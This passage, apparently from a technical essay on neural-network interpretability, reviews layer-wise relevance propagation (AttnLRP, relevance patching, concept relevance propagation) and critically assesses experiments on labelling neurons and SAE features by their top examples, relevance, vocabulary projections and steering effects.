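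Earlier versions of LRP forced all the relevance back into the match scores. A match score of zero could then receive some, and the next step back would divide by zero or a number very close to it. On a question about a Wikipedia article on Mount Everest, Achtibat and colleagues found that such rules produced relevances with magnitudes as large as $10^{15}$, while their own rule produced values between −4 and 4. Another earlier variant, CP-LRP, avoids these extreme values by treating the attention weights as constants, but it assigns no relevance to the queries and keys, the vectors that a model compares to determine where it attends.

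The second operation is multiplication. An attention head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and both depend on the input. The product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither contributes anything without the other. The rule therefore gives each factor half of the relevance, whatever their sizes. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order of joining, leads to the same split. Applying the linear rule to both factors separately would give each the full amount and double the total. The equal split also applies to the product inside each neuron of newer models such as Llama.

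The third, normalisation, divides a vector by a measure of its own size. If every entry grows by 10%, the output stays the same, so the effects of the entries cancel and their activation-times-gradient scores add up to almost zero. A straightforward linear approximation would therefore lose nearly all the relevance at every normalisation layer. AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged. Ali and others proposed this in 2022 as a practical fix, and Achtibat and colleagues show that it follows from taking the linear approximation at zero.

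In software, these rules are implemented as a modified backward pass. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution*, a documentation page for the AttnLRP code, explains that tracing one output also gives the relevance of every neuron. Its example is "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", which the model continues with "dogs". In the early layers, the largest share of relevance lies on the final "my", with some on a fragment of "cats", the earlier "dogs" and the start-of-text token. In later layers, almost all of it lies on "my", where the model assembles its prediction. A neuron can thus have a different relevance at each position, so a single score for the whole text has to combine them. *CRANE* (2026), which looks for neurons specific to one language, aggregates each neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text. With a plain sum, +2 on one token and −2 on another would cancel, making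 the neuron look irrelevant.

### What the perturbation tests measured

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on 4,000 Wikipedia passages with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They scored each token by its relevance to the model's next-word prediction. They then removed the tokens one by one, starting with the most relevant, by replacing their embeddings with zeros, and recorded the predicted word's logit at each step. A second run started with the least relevant tokens. If the scores are good, the logit should fall quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. The area between the two curves measures this difference, and amounts to the average gap between the two runs' logits over all the removal steps.

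The area was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP, 4.05 for integrated gradients and 0.18 for activation times gradient, applied here to the input embeddings. Random scores gave −0.07, so activation times gradient, the simplest gradient method, did hardly better than chance. Replacing only CP-LRP's attention rules with those of AttnLRP raised its area to 9.49, and also splitting relevance equally in the feed-forward blocks raised it to 10.93. AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP was larger in models with more products and softmaxes. When Mixtral 8x7B answered questions about a passage, AttnLRP's most relevant token lay inside the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. For Flan-T5-XL, which has a simpler feed-forward block, the figures were 94% and 91%.

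These 2024 results concern input words, but labelling a unit requires evidence about the unit itself. Relevance passes through the units before it reaches the words, so bad rules in the middle of the network would probably make the word scores worse too, but the test doesn't measure any neuron's score directly. A competing method based on attention weights and gradients came fairly close to AttnLRP on the same passages, with 9.79, even though it cannot score feed-forward neurons.

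A text with zeros in place of some words is also unlike anything in the model's training, so part of the fall in the logit may come from that unfamiliarity and not from the loss of the words. To rule this out, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if the scores predict the effects of interventions and training has prepared the model for the disturbed states. Few tests on ordinary models would meet that standard. Measuring the area between two curves reduces the problem, since both orders of removal produce unfamiliar texts, but doesn't eliminate it.

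### Relevance patching

Activation patching offers a more direct check on scores inside the network. A researcher runs the model on two versions of a text, replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measures the change in the output. This is a real intervention, but it requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

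$$\hat{c}_i = \big(a_i(x_{\text{patch}}) - a_i(x_{\text{original}})\big)\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a_i} .$$

Apart from the sign, this is activation times gradient with the second text as the baseline. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with an LRP coefficient, the component's relevance divided by its activation. RelP takes no more compute.

Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with actual patching on sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", which a model should continue with "Anna". They tested eight models on 100 pairs of sentences, in which the two names swap roles between the first sentence and the second. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with the measured effects in four of the models, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

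| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

For feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching was no better than guessing, while RelP came close to the real effects. Attribution patching did better than RelP in only one of the 24 comparisons, on attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's estimates agreed only moderately with the effects measured by intervention. One large model isn't enough to show that size was the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 results hold for the models people now use.

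Jafari and colleagues also added up the scores within each component, so the correlations describe whole components, not single neurons. Arora and colleagues provide some evidence about single neurons. They used RelP to find a circuit of about 200 neurons and checked it on the original model, without the modified backward pass. RelP helped less with SAE features. It slightly improved the circuits for SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs and did not improve those for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

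More recently, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of methods on a public benchmark. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as the better methods did, but ranked feed-forward blocks, which contain the neurons, differently. AttnLRP's rankings were close to those from direct interventions. A new method that learns the ranking by training outperformed all of these. It led the benchmark's official leaderboard with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, it needs a training run for each task, and it produces one ranking for a whole dataset, so it cannot show which units mattered on a particular passage.

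### One input, one target, one rule

Every score that comes from a single backward pass is a local approximation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes, but only for components whose estimates look unreliable. Correcting 7% of the components in Pythia-410M reduced the median error by 10%. Correcting 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced it by 24%, and correcting 19% in Gemma 2 2B reduced it by 30%.

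Attention can cause much larger errors. Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.001. The slope of that weight with respect to its match score is also about 0.001, so a linear estimate predicts that raising the match score by 7 would raise the weight to about 0.008, when it would actually rise to about 0.52. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after a change of about $\log(1/\alpha)$ in the match score. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching missed many important components for this reason, especially among queries and keys. Its correction recomputes the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model.

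Backup components are a problem even for an exact calculation, because the same unit can have a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on what the score measures. Suppose two units both have activation 1, and the target equals the sum of their activations but cannot exceed 1, so either unit would be enough by itself. Activation times gradient gives each unit a score of 0, because the target is flat at that point, and removing either one changes nothing. Integrated gradients and LRP give each unit 0.5, a fair share of their joint effect. If the slope is taken where both units are at zero, each gets a score of 1, which is the effect of restoring either one alone. Attribution patching can take the slope at either point. Jafari and colleagues evaluated it on the original text, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) evaluates it on the altered text.

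A backup unit may also be inactive until another unit fails. Its activation on the undisturbed text is zero, so all of these methods score it zero when the baseline is zero, and only an intervention on the other unit will reveal it. As Arora and colleagues point out in *Matryoshka attribution*, the effects of components need not add up, so a complete causal account would have to test every subset of them. For 20 units, that would take more than a million runs.

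Scores also depend on the choice of rules, which can differ even between methods with the same name. Jafari and colleagues applied no special rule to attention in their experiments with RelP, whereas Arora and Wu's version treats the attention weights as constants. With constant weights, a unit that affects the output only by changing where a later head attends gets a score of zero. Some SAE features appear to work this way. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that swapping a model's whole internal state had 90% of its usual effect when the attention weights stayed fixed, so the effect missed may be small on average. But that average is weak evidence about the few units that work mainly through attention.

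There is no general theory for choosing the right LRP rules for a new architecture. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), which applies LRP to models of gene activity, tries several combinations of rules for each model and keeps the one that does best in a perturbation test. This is sensible, but the scores then depend on the test, including what replaces the removed inputs.

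Even a perfectly accurate score would apply only to one text and one target. Unit B's score of 1.84 is evidence that it pushed the output towards "tea" over "coffee" after "scones", but it may push the output away from "tea" in a sentence about breakfast in Rome. Finding out what the unit usually does requires scores on many texts, and the average can be low even if the unit matters a great deal in a few of them.

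## Naming a neuron from its relevance and its top examples

A relevance score picks out a neuron that contributed to an output but gives no clue to the neuron's meaning. Top-activating examples suggest a meaning but leave open whether the neuron contributed to anything. Achtibat and colleagues therefore combine the two. With a vocabulary projection and an intervention added, the procedure has six steps:

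1. Run the model on a prompt, pass the logit of its prediction backwards with LRP, and rank the units by relevance.
2. Search a corpus for the passages on which a high-ranking unit is most active.
3. On each passage, start another backward pass from the unit's own activation and highlight the words that account for it.
4. Project the unit's output direction onto the vocabulary and read off the tokens it promotes.
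5. Write a label that fits both the highlighted words and the promoted tokens.
6. Change the unit's activation on the prompt and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

Labelling only a few units this way takes little compute, because steps 1 and 2 cover every unit at once and step 3 takes one more backward pass per passage.

Step 3 finds the words that caused the activation. For a unit active on the final "of" in "The coldest month is January, with an average of", the cause might be "coldest".

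The link between steps 1 and 2 is weaker. The ranking comes from one prompt and the examples come from a corpus, and the unit may be doing different things in the two. Suppose its activation is 2 on the prompt but between 8 and 9 on its top ten passages. The label then describes what the unit does at activations of 8 to 9. Choi and colleagues found neurons that contributed to an answer at activations below the range their labels covered. It would help to compare the unit's activation on the prompt with its activations on the passages, and to apply step 3 to the prompt to see whether the same sort of word is responsible.

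### The ice bear experiment

Achtibat and colleagues tried the procedure on Phi-1.5, a small open model released by Microsoft in 2023 with just under 200,000 feed-forward neurons. The model completes "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", and they traced relevance back from this prediction. Outside the first three layers, most of the highest-ranking neurons were in the middle of the network, and one of them, neuron 3948 in layer 17, stood out.

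The neuron's top-activating examples come from a dataset of Wikipedia summaries. One sentence gives January as the coldest month, at about −6 °C, another mentions 37 °C and "near-freezing", and a third is about how low winter temperatures can fall. The words highlighted in step 3 include "coldest", "freezing", "winter" and "January". In the vocabulary projection, "freezing" scores 1.07, "Arctic" 0.76, "skiing" 0.55 and "Rudolph", presumably the reindeer, 0.39.

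Here the two kinds of evidence together are more informative than either would be alone. All three sentences are about temperatures, so "temperatures" would fit them almost as well as "cold". The projection supports "cold", because skiing and Rudolph are much more closely related to winter than to temperature readings.

The second prompt was "Children love to eat sugar and", which the model continued with "sweets". The most relevant neuron was 5687 in layer 18, and its projection contains words related to candy, sweetness and temptation. Achtibat and colleagues then changed the earlier bear prompt slightly, to "Ice bears live in the", and switched off neuron 3948 while strongly amplifying neuron 5687. The model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store".

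In a separate test they amplified neuron 4104 in layer 17, and the prediction changed to "desert". Their diagram suggests that they switched off neuron 3948 in this test too. The highlighted words for neuron 4104 include "dry spells", "little water" and "arid climates", but also "Tamil". "Tamil" may come from a passage about drought in southern India, or the neuron may have a second meaning. We can't tell which from the list alone.

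They also describe three other neurons, without interventions:

| Neuron | Layer | Theme of the top passages | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3948 | 17 | cold | switched off while 5687 was amplified |
| 5687 | 18 | sweets and sugar | amplified: "candy store" |
| 4104 | 17 | dryness | amplified: "desert" |
| 256 | 18 | transport, especially railways | none |
| 2207 | 20 | teachers, especially in cases of misconduct | none |
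| 922 | 18 | scientific descriptions of plants | none |

### How much the experiment supports

The claim that neuron 3948 helped to produce "Arctic" most needed testing, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. Achtibat and colleagues report no result for switching off this neuron alone. Switching off only neuron 5687 might have produced much the same output, including the candy store.

The amplification is also hard to interpret, because a large enough change to almost any neuron will alter the output. Suppose a neuron's projection score for "candy" is 0.8. At an activation of 2, it adds 1.6 to the logit, multiplying the odds of "candy" against a token with a score of zero by about five. At an activation of 20, it adds 16, multiplying those odds by nearly nine million. The model's final normalisation would reduce the second figure, probably by a lot, but the neuron would still dominate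 the prediction. The same would happen with a neuron that the model never uses for anything to do with sweets, if it happened to have a similar projection score for "candy".

The result is still informative about the output side of the label. The model produced a grammatical phrase about a sweet shop rather than repeating one word, so the later layers could evidently use the added direction to produce coherent text. But because the test forced the activation to a chosen value, it doesn't show which texts normally activate the neuron, or whether the model relies on the neuron when it writes about sweets without this intervention.

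The result would have been much easier to judge with comparison neurons. One could amplify fifty randomly chosen neurons from the same layer by the same amount and count how often the output matched the theme of the neuron's vocabulary projection. If it did for most of them, the candy store result would show that vocabulary projection works in layer 18, but not that the procedure had found a special neuron.

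The pieces of evidence also overlap somewhat. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit for "Arctic" is its activation multiplied by its projection score for that token. Ranking neurons by their relevance to "Arctic" therefore favours those with "Arctic" high in their projection, so agreement between steps 1 and 4 is partly built in. The passages are more independent evidence, because the ranking doesn't guarantee that a neuron that promotes "Arctic" will be most active on sentences about cold. This one is, which seems to me the best evidence for its label.

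However, Achtibat and colleagues describe only six neurons, all of which look clear, and they give no score for any label. Among almost 200,000 neurons, one would expect to find six clear ones even if most were a muddle. They write that such neurons show "remarkable disentanglement", meaning that each seems to stand for one thing, but leave it to future work to measure how common this is. (They call them "knowledge neurons", a disputed term for feed-forward neurons that supposedly store facts.)

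The examples also come from a single corpus, which matters because the BERT results varied so much between corpora. For example, a teacher who isn't otherwise famous may well have a Wikipedia article because of a scandal, so the misconduct in the teacher neuron's top passages could reflect who gets an article more than what the neuron responds to. Testing the neuron on passages from novels or school websites would help to settle this.

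Without an intervention, even a good attribution method can mislead about which units matter. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested scores for SAE features against interventions. They used GPT-2 Small, a dictionary of 32,768 features for its layer 7, and a task of judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, can score a feature on each sentence, and these scores can be averaged over many sentences. The per-sentence scores predicted the direction of a feature's effect better than the averaged scores did. Their apparent advantage in predicting which features mattered most came from the fact that some features are active on a given sentence and others are not.

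The same could happen in step 1, where an inactive neuron has no relevance and any active one has an advantage. A fair comparison would therefore be between neuron 3948 and other neurons that were about as active on the same prompt. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace an intervention.

### Sending relevance through one unit

The Phi-1.5 experiment used relevance to choose which neurons to examine, but not to choose their examples. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from largely the same group, introduced a method for image classifiers that uses relevance for both. The unit in these networks is usually a channel, a detector that the network applies at every position in the image, much as a language model applies each neuron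 to every token.

Ordinary LRP produces a heatmap of the pixels that mattered for an output such as "dog", but this map adds together the contributions of all the channels. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) separates them by blocking the backward pass everywhere except at chosen units. If $z_{ij}$ is what input $i$ contributes to the sum $z_j$ at unit $j$, the rule is

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\; \mathbb{1}[\,j \in \theta\,]\; R_j(x \mid \theta) .$$

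This is the usual LRP rule with a factor of 1 for the units in the chosen set $\theta$ and 0 for all others in that layer. Layers where the researcher chooses no units pass on all of their relevance. Choosing the output "dog" and a channel for fur produces a map of where fur contributed to "dog", and the values on the map add up to that channel's total contribution.

A feature's total relevance can differ greatly from how bright it looks in a heatmap. Suppose fur contributes 4 to the "dog" output, spread over 400 pixels, and the eyes contribute 2, spread over 20 pixels. Each eye pixel then has a value of 0.1 and each fur pixel 0.01, so the eyes look ten times as bright although fur contributed twice as much. In a similar example, Achtibat and colleagues found that fur mattered more than the eyes, which was not clear from the ordinary heatmap.

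CRP can also start from the unit's own activation instead of the output, as in step 3 of the labelling procedure. If the unit is active in only one place, both maps are the same except for scale and possibly sign, because the layers below the unit divide its relevance in the same proportions either way. If the unit is active in several places, starting from the activation gives most weight to the places where the unit is most active, while starting from the output gives most weight to those where its activity affected the answer.

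### Relevance maximisation

The second part of the method, relevance maximisation, changes how the examples are chosen. If $p$ runs over the places in an image, or the tokens in a text, the two ways of finding a unit's best example are

$$x^{*}_{\text{act}} = \arg\max_x \max_p\, a_p(x), \qquad x^{*}_{\text{rel}} = \arg\max_x \max_p\, R_p(x \mid y) .$$

Activation maximisation finds the highest activation anywhere in the dataset, and the relevance-based method finds the highest relevance to an output $y$. Either method can also sum the values over all positions instead of taking the largest.

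A unit's relevance is its activation multiplied by a coefficient that depends on how the rest of the network uses that activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 and a coefficient of 0.05 on one input, and an activation of 3 and a coefficient of 0.6 on another. Its relevance is 0.45 on the first input and 1.8 on the second, so activation maximisation ranks the first input higher, while relevance maximisation ranks the second higher.

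The coefficient can even be zero when the activation is very high. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\, x_1 - 2x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the activations of two units. If $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 4$, the result is zero, and neither unit has any relevance through this route. If $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 0$, the result is 2, and the first unit receives all the relevance. A search for high values of $x_1$ would find the first case, although $x_1$ contributes only in the second.

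Achtibat and colleagues measured how closely activation and relevance agree in ResNet, a widely used image classifier. For one strongly activating neuron, the two had a correlation of 0.547 across images, so either one accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. They also took the average activation and the average relevance of each neuron in one channel, where a neuron is the channel at one position in the image. The correlation between these averages was only 0.111. Both figures illustrate that activation and relevance can differ, but they come from a single layer of one network and are weak evidence of how much the two differ in general.

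Because the output $y$ appears in the definition, a single unit has a different set of examples for each output. One channel of VGG-16, another image classifier, contributed most to the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen". The examples for these classes show red berries, red stripes and the red flesh on a hen's head, so it is easy to see that their common theme is the colour. The theme is harder to spot when all classes are mixed together, because the objects vary so much. Activation maximisation can also produce a separate set for each class, but only if the images are first sorted by their true class. Even then, a unit that is active on a picture of a hen may have contributed nothing to the answer "hen".

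### Where the two sets of examples disagree

For another VGG-16 channel, the images with the highest activation show lines such as cat whiskers and spider webs, which suggests the label "thin white lines". The images with the highest relevance mostly contain writing, much of it faint watermarks on photographs of safes, whistles, mops, can openers and other objects. The classifier had learned to use these watermarks as a clue to the class. Achtibat and colleagues switched off the channels that responded to the watermark on a picture of a safe, and found that the channels had helped but the classifier could recognise the safe without them.

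Both labels are correct. "Thin white lines" describes what the channel responds to, and "writing" describes the use that contributes most to the classifier's answers. Someone checking whether the classifier was cheating would have learned nothing from the first label. Deleting the channel because of the second label would have damaged the recognition of pumas, because the classifier also uses the channel to detect their whiskers.

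A simpler case is the first layer of a network that classifies birds, where one can read a channel's function directly from its weights. Two channels had their highest activations on green images, so activation maximisation would label both "green". Relevance maximisation showed that one of them mattered mainly for yellow. This fits the weights, which show that both channels respond to green light, but red inhibits one and blue inhibits the other. Yellow light consists of red and green, so only the channel that red does not inhibit stays highly active on yellow. The most activating images did not reveal this difference because pure green excites both channels most.

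Units with similar activations can also have opposite effects on a prediction. In VGG-16, a group of channels responds to buttons and keys. On a picture of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons contributed to the correct answer, while one for rectangular keyboard keys counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, the pattern was almost exactly reversed. "Buttons" is a reasonable label for all three channels, but it leaves out the difference that the classifier uses to tell the objects apart.

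Relevance-based examples also depended less on the arbitrary choice between ranking images by a channel's highest value in any one place and ranking them by the sum over all places. Across the layers of VGG-16, the relevance-based sets changed less on average than the activation-based sets when Achtibat and colleagues switched from one method to the other. For one channel, both relevance rankings and the ranking by summed activation produced pictures with a maritime theme, while the ranking by highest activation mostly produced the legs of long-haired dogs. The same choice arises for texts, where one can take a neuron's highest value on any token or add up its values over the passage.

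The activation-based and relevance-based sets had an average overlap below 0.3, even in the version where they were most alike. This doesn't mean that they usually lead to different labels, because in the early layers thousands of images may contain a red stripe, and two entirely different sets of those images can lead to the same label.

### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people understand a classifier. They trained two versions of VGG-16 on images with a thick black border. One relied heavily on the border, and its score for the correct class fell by an average of 31% when they cropped the border out. The other's score fell by an average of 0.3%. They showed explanations of the classifiers' answers to 125 people recruited online, 25 for each of five explanation methods, and asked whether the border had influenced the answer.

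Participants shown CRP with relevance-based examples recognised an influence in 89% of the cases where there was one, and correctly ruled it out in 73% of the others. The figures were 75% and 53% for Grad-CAM, the next best method, and 54% and 50% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. Yet the integrated gradients group was the most confident, and the CRP group gave its explanations the lowest rating for clarity.

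This is good evidence that a plain heatmap is not enough for such a task, but the study did not test whether choosing examples by relevance is better than choosing them by activation. The CRP group saw separate heatmaps for the most relevant channels, along with example images and suggested labels for those channels, while the other four groups saw only a single heatmap. Any of these additions could account for the better results. A test of the two ways of choosing examples would need another group with the same heatmaps and labels but with examples chosen by activation.

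Participants also knew in advance to look for the border. Finding a fault that nobody suspects, such as the watermarks, is harder, and the study doesn't measure how well people can do it.

### Choosing by relevance or by activation

Whether to choose a unit's top examples by relevance or by activation depends on what the label is for. Relevance is better for explaining why a model gives certain answers, or for predicting how they would change without the unit, because it leaves out inputs on which the unit is active but doesn't affect the answer. Achtibat and colleagues give this as their main reason for using relevance. They add that the highest activations can come from odd inputs that the model rarely receives in practice.

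Anyone using a unit as a detector needs to know everything it responds to. Suppose a researcher sets an alarm to go off whenever a neuron labelled "threats of violence" is active. If the neuron is also active on football reports, where it has no effect on the model's next words, the alarm will go off on those reports too. Examples chosen by activation might show this problem, while examples chosen by relevance would not. Examples chosen by activation also show what the unit might do on other data, since a response that doesn't affect the answers in one dataset may affect them in another.

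Unlike activations, which are exact, relevance is an estimate, so the top of a relevance ranking will include inputs for which the estimate is much too high. With the older, unstable LRP rules for attention, the top might have consisted entirely of numerical errors. Relevance also grows with the output that it distributes, so inputs with a very high logit tend to rank near the top unless the researcher first divides by the total.

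Achtibat and colleagues present relevance maximisation as a complement to activation maximisation and recommend looking at the top examples from both. That seems right, particularly where the two sets disagree. A label that fits both sets is safer than one based on either alone, and a disagreement is a sign that what the unit responds to and what it is used for need separate descriptions. But neither set can be used to test the label. The unit will be relevant in any passage chosen for its high relevance, so the label has to be checked on passages that weren't used to write it.

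### Relevance maximisation for text

Hardly any published work seems to apply relevance maximisation to language models. The Phi-1.5 experiment, which shares five authors with the work on images, chose its examples by activation. LXT's documentation also recommends combining activation maximisation with relevance to label neurons in language models, but its example code only traces relevance through the layers.

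*CRANE* comes closest to relevance maximisation, which ranks texts by their relevance value for a neuron. It computes a single such value for each neuron on each text, but uses the values to select neurons rather than to find examples for labelling them.

Labelling methods for SAE features also rely on activation. *Circuit Insights* (2025) compares its approach with two of them, the Neuronpedia labels and a method that Puri and others introduced in 2025. The latter stores the 1,000 highest activations of each feature and shows the explainer model a random 15 of them. Random sampling makes the examples more varied, but they all come from the top of the activation range and none of them depends on an output.

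The amount of computation required is probably part of the reason. An image classifier gives one answer per image, so one backward pass is enough. Achtibat and colleagues collected both kinds of example from 50,000 images, for every convolutional layer of VGG-16, in less than half an hour on a single graphics card. A language model makes a prediction at every token, so keeping the relevance for each prediction separate in a 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 backward passes, whereas one forward pass yields all the activations. A single backward pass could start from all the predictions at once, but then a neuron that helped one prediction and harmed another might score near zero.

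Searching for only a few chosen outputs takes much less computation. Finding where neuron 3948 contributed most to "Arctic" would require a backward pass only at the places in the corpus where the next word is "Arctic", and likewise for "skiing" or "freezing". If the examples for all three words were about low temperatures, the label "cold" would have much better support than it has now. If the examples for "skiing" were lists of Olympic events with no mention of the weather, the label would need to change, even though the neuron's top-activating sentences would still be about winter.

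## Output effects as evidence for a label

Example passages show only a unit's inputs, whether a researcher chooses them by activation or by relevance. An explainer model that sees nothing else has to guess how the unit affects the output, and the natural guess is that it promotes more of whatever activates it. For the feature that fires on business competition and promotes words of war, the label "competition between companies" would fit the top passages well, but amplifying the feature to make a model write about business would probably produce text about war.

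*Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a similar feature in layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. The words that most activate it include "Election", "Inauguration", "Race" and "funeral", and the tokens it promotes include "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to promote the time word that follows the name of an event, as in "election year". An explainer model given only one kind of evidence did not describe this pattern. From the passages that activate the feature, it produced the label "References to political events and milestones", and from the promoted tokens, it produced a label saying that the feature probably had to do with scheduling or planning.

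Automatic labelling often does not use output effects at all. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a forum post that evaluates 50 features, notes that some are easier to explain by their effect on the output, but that Delphi, a labelling tool, does not use the tokens a feature promotes.

### Three kinds of evidence for the explainer

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on three kinds of evidence, using GPT-4o mini as the explainer:

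- MaxAct uses the top-activating passages. For most features, they took these labels from Neuronpedia.
- VocabProj uses the vocabulary projection, and gives the explainer the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange uses steering. It forces the unit to a high activation $m$ on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, and gives the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking by average change in logit.

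If $\ell_w(n)$ is the normal logit of token $w$ at position $n$, and $\ell_w^{m}(n)$ is its logit under steering, the TokenChange score is the average difference over all $N = 1{,}024$ positions:

$$\Delta_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\ell_w^{m}(n) - \ell_w(n)\big) .$$

Unlike VocabProj, TokenChange includes how later layers respond to the unit's output direction. Suppose the direct path raises "tea" by 1, but a later layer responds to the same direction by lowering "tea" by 3 and raising "cup" by 2. VocabProj would list "tea" as a promoted token, while TokenChange would list "cup". But TokenChange forces the unit to be active in random text where it would normally be inactive. If a unit promotes "year" only after the name of an event, averaging over random positions may hide most of that effect.

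Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that projecting every neuron in Gemma 2 2B with VocabProj takes about 140 times less computation than running the model on 25,000 short passages to find top examples. TokenChange needs separate model runs for each unit.

They also combined the three kinds of evidence, either by giving all the raw material to the explainer at once or by joining the three labels end to end. Asking a model to merge the labels into a single summary worked less well.

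### An input test and an output test

For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a label and writes five sentences $t^{+}$ that should activate the unit and five neutral sentences $t^{-}$ that should not. With $a(t)$ again standing for the unit's highest activation on any token of a text, the label passes if

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} a(t_j^{+}) \;>\; \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} a(t_j^{-}) .$$

This test is easy to pass. If a feature fires only on tennis, the label "sport" will pass as long as one of the five sentences mentions tennis. The test is also easier for neuron labels than for SAE feature labels. An SAE feature's label fails if the feature is inactive on all ten sentences, because zero is not greater than zero. A neuron usually has some activation on every token, so even a meaningless label should pass about half the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail threshold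 may oversimplify a unit's behaviour.

In the output test, the researchers hold the unit's activation at a fixed value while the model continues three short openings, such as "I think" and "We", for up to 25 tokens each. They do this at two positive and two negative values, which gives twelve texts. They produce two more sets of twelve by steering two randomly chosen units in the same way. A judge model reads the label and all three sets and picks the set that fits the label best. A judge guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

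The candy store experiment showed that steering strength matters a great deal. Here the researchers chose strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount (a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.25 or 0.5). This makes the units more comparable, whatever the size of their output directions. Stronger steering gave similar scores on 800 features but often ruined the text. At a divergence of 1, for example, a feature related to buying things produced little except the word "purchase".

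The negative values probably add noise. With positive values, a feature labelled "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions" produced sentences about the opioid crisis and an invasion of worms in a barn. With negative values, it produced remarks about films and software instructions, which would not help the judge.

### Which labels passed

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested 4,160 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, 2,560 from Llama 3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. They also tested 2,560 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed the input test, then the percentage that passed the output test. The margin of error is at most about three percentage points.

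| Units | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All evidence given at once | Three labels joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual-stream features | 57 / 49 | 50 / 57 | 45 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 58 / 67 |
| Gemma 2 2B, feed-forward features | 50 / 35 | 21 / 37 | 22 / 40 | 56 / 49 | 32 / 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual-stream features | 30 / 72 | 18 / 64 | 21 / 72 | 36 / 71 | 29 / 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, feed-forward features | 56 / 50 | 20 / 48 | 25 / 53 | 63 / 52 | 39 / 56 |
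| GPT-2 small, residual-stream features | 44 / 44 | 24 / 43 | 25 / 43 | 60 / 47 | 42 / 47 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward features | 40 / 34 | 6 / 38 | 6 / 37 | 50 / 37 | 24 / 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons | 86 / 37 | 71 / 46 | 74 / 44 | 86 / 42 | 85 / 45 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that labels based on inputs do best on the input test and labels based on outputs do best on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points. The input results clearly support this, with MaxAct beating VocabProj in all seven groups by 6 to 36 points. The output results are more mixed. VocabProj scored lower than MaxAct in three of the seven groups and never beat it by more than 9 points. TokenChange beat MaxAct in six groups, but by only 0.2 points in one of them.

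Many labels based on passages still gave very little information about effects. With MaxAct labels for feed-forward features in Gemma, the judge was right 35% of the time, hardly better than guessing. If the judge guessed whenever a label was no help, it recognised the effect of only about 3% of these features. With joined labels for Gemma's residual-stream features, the judge was right 67% of the time, so by the same calculation it recognised the effect of about half of them.

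Combined evidence gave the best results for most SAE features. On Gemma's residual-stream features, giving the explainer all the evidence at once raised the input score by 10 points over the best single method and the output score by 8. Joining the finished labels from the single methods gave the highest output score in four of the seven groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that some of the improvement may come from length, since a longer label gives the sentence writer more chances to use a word that activates the feature.

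Combining made little difference for neurons, where VocabProj alone had the best output score. The labels that Choi and colleagues selected from many candidates for the same model passed the input test 90% of the time and the output test 39% of the time. Choosing the candidate that best predicts activations therefore did little to improve results on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also cite Paulo and colleagues, who found that several input-based scores correlated negatively with a score based on intervention.

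### Noise, and labels that disagree

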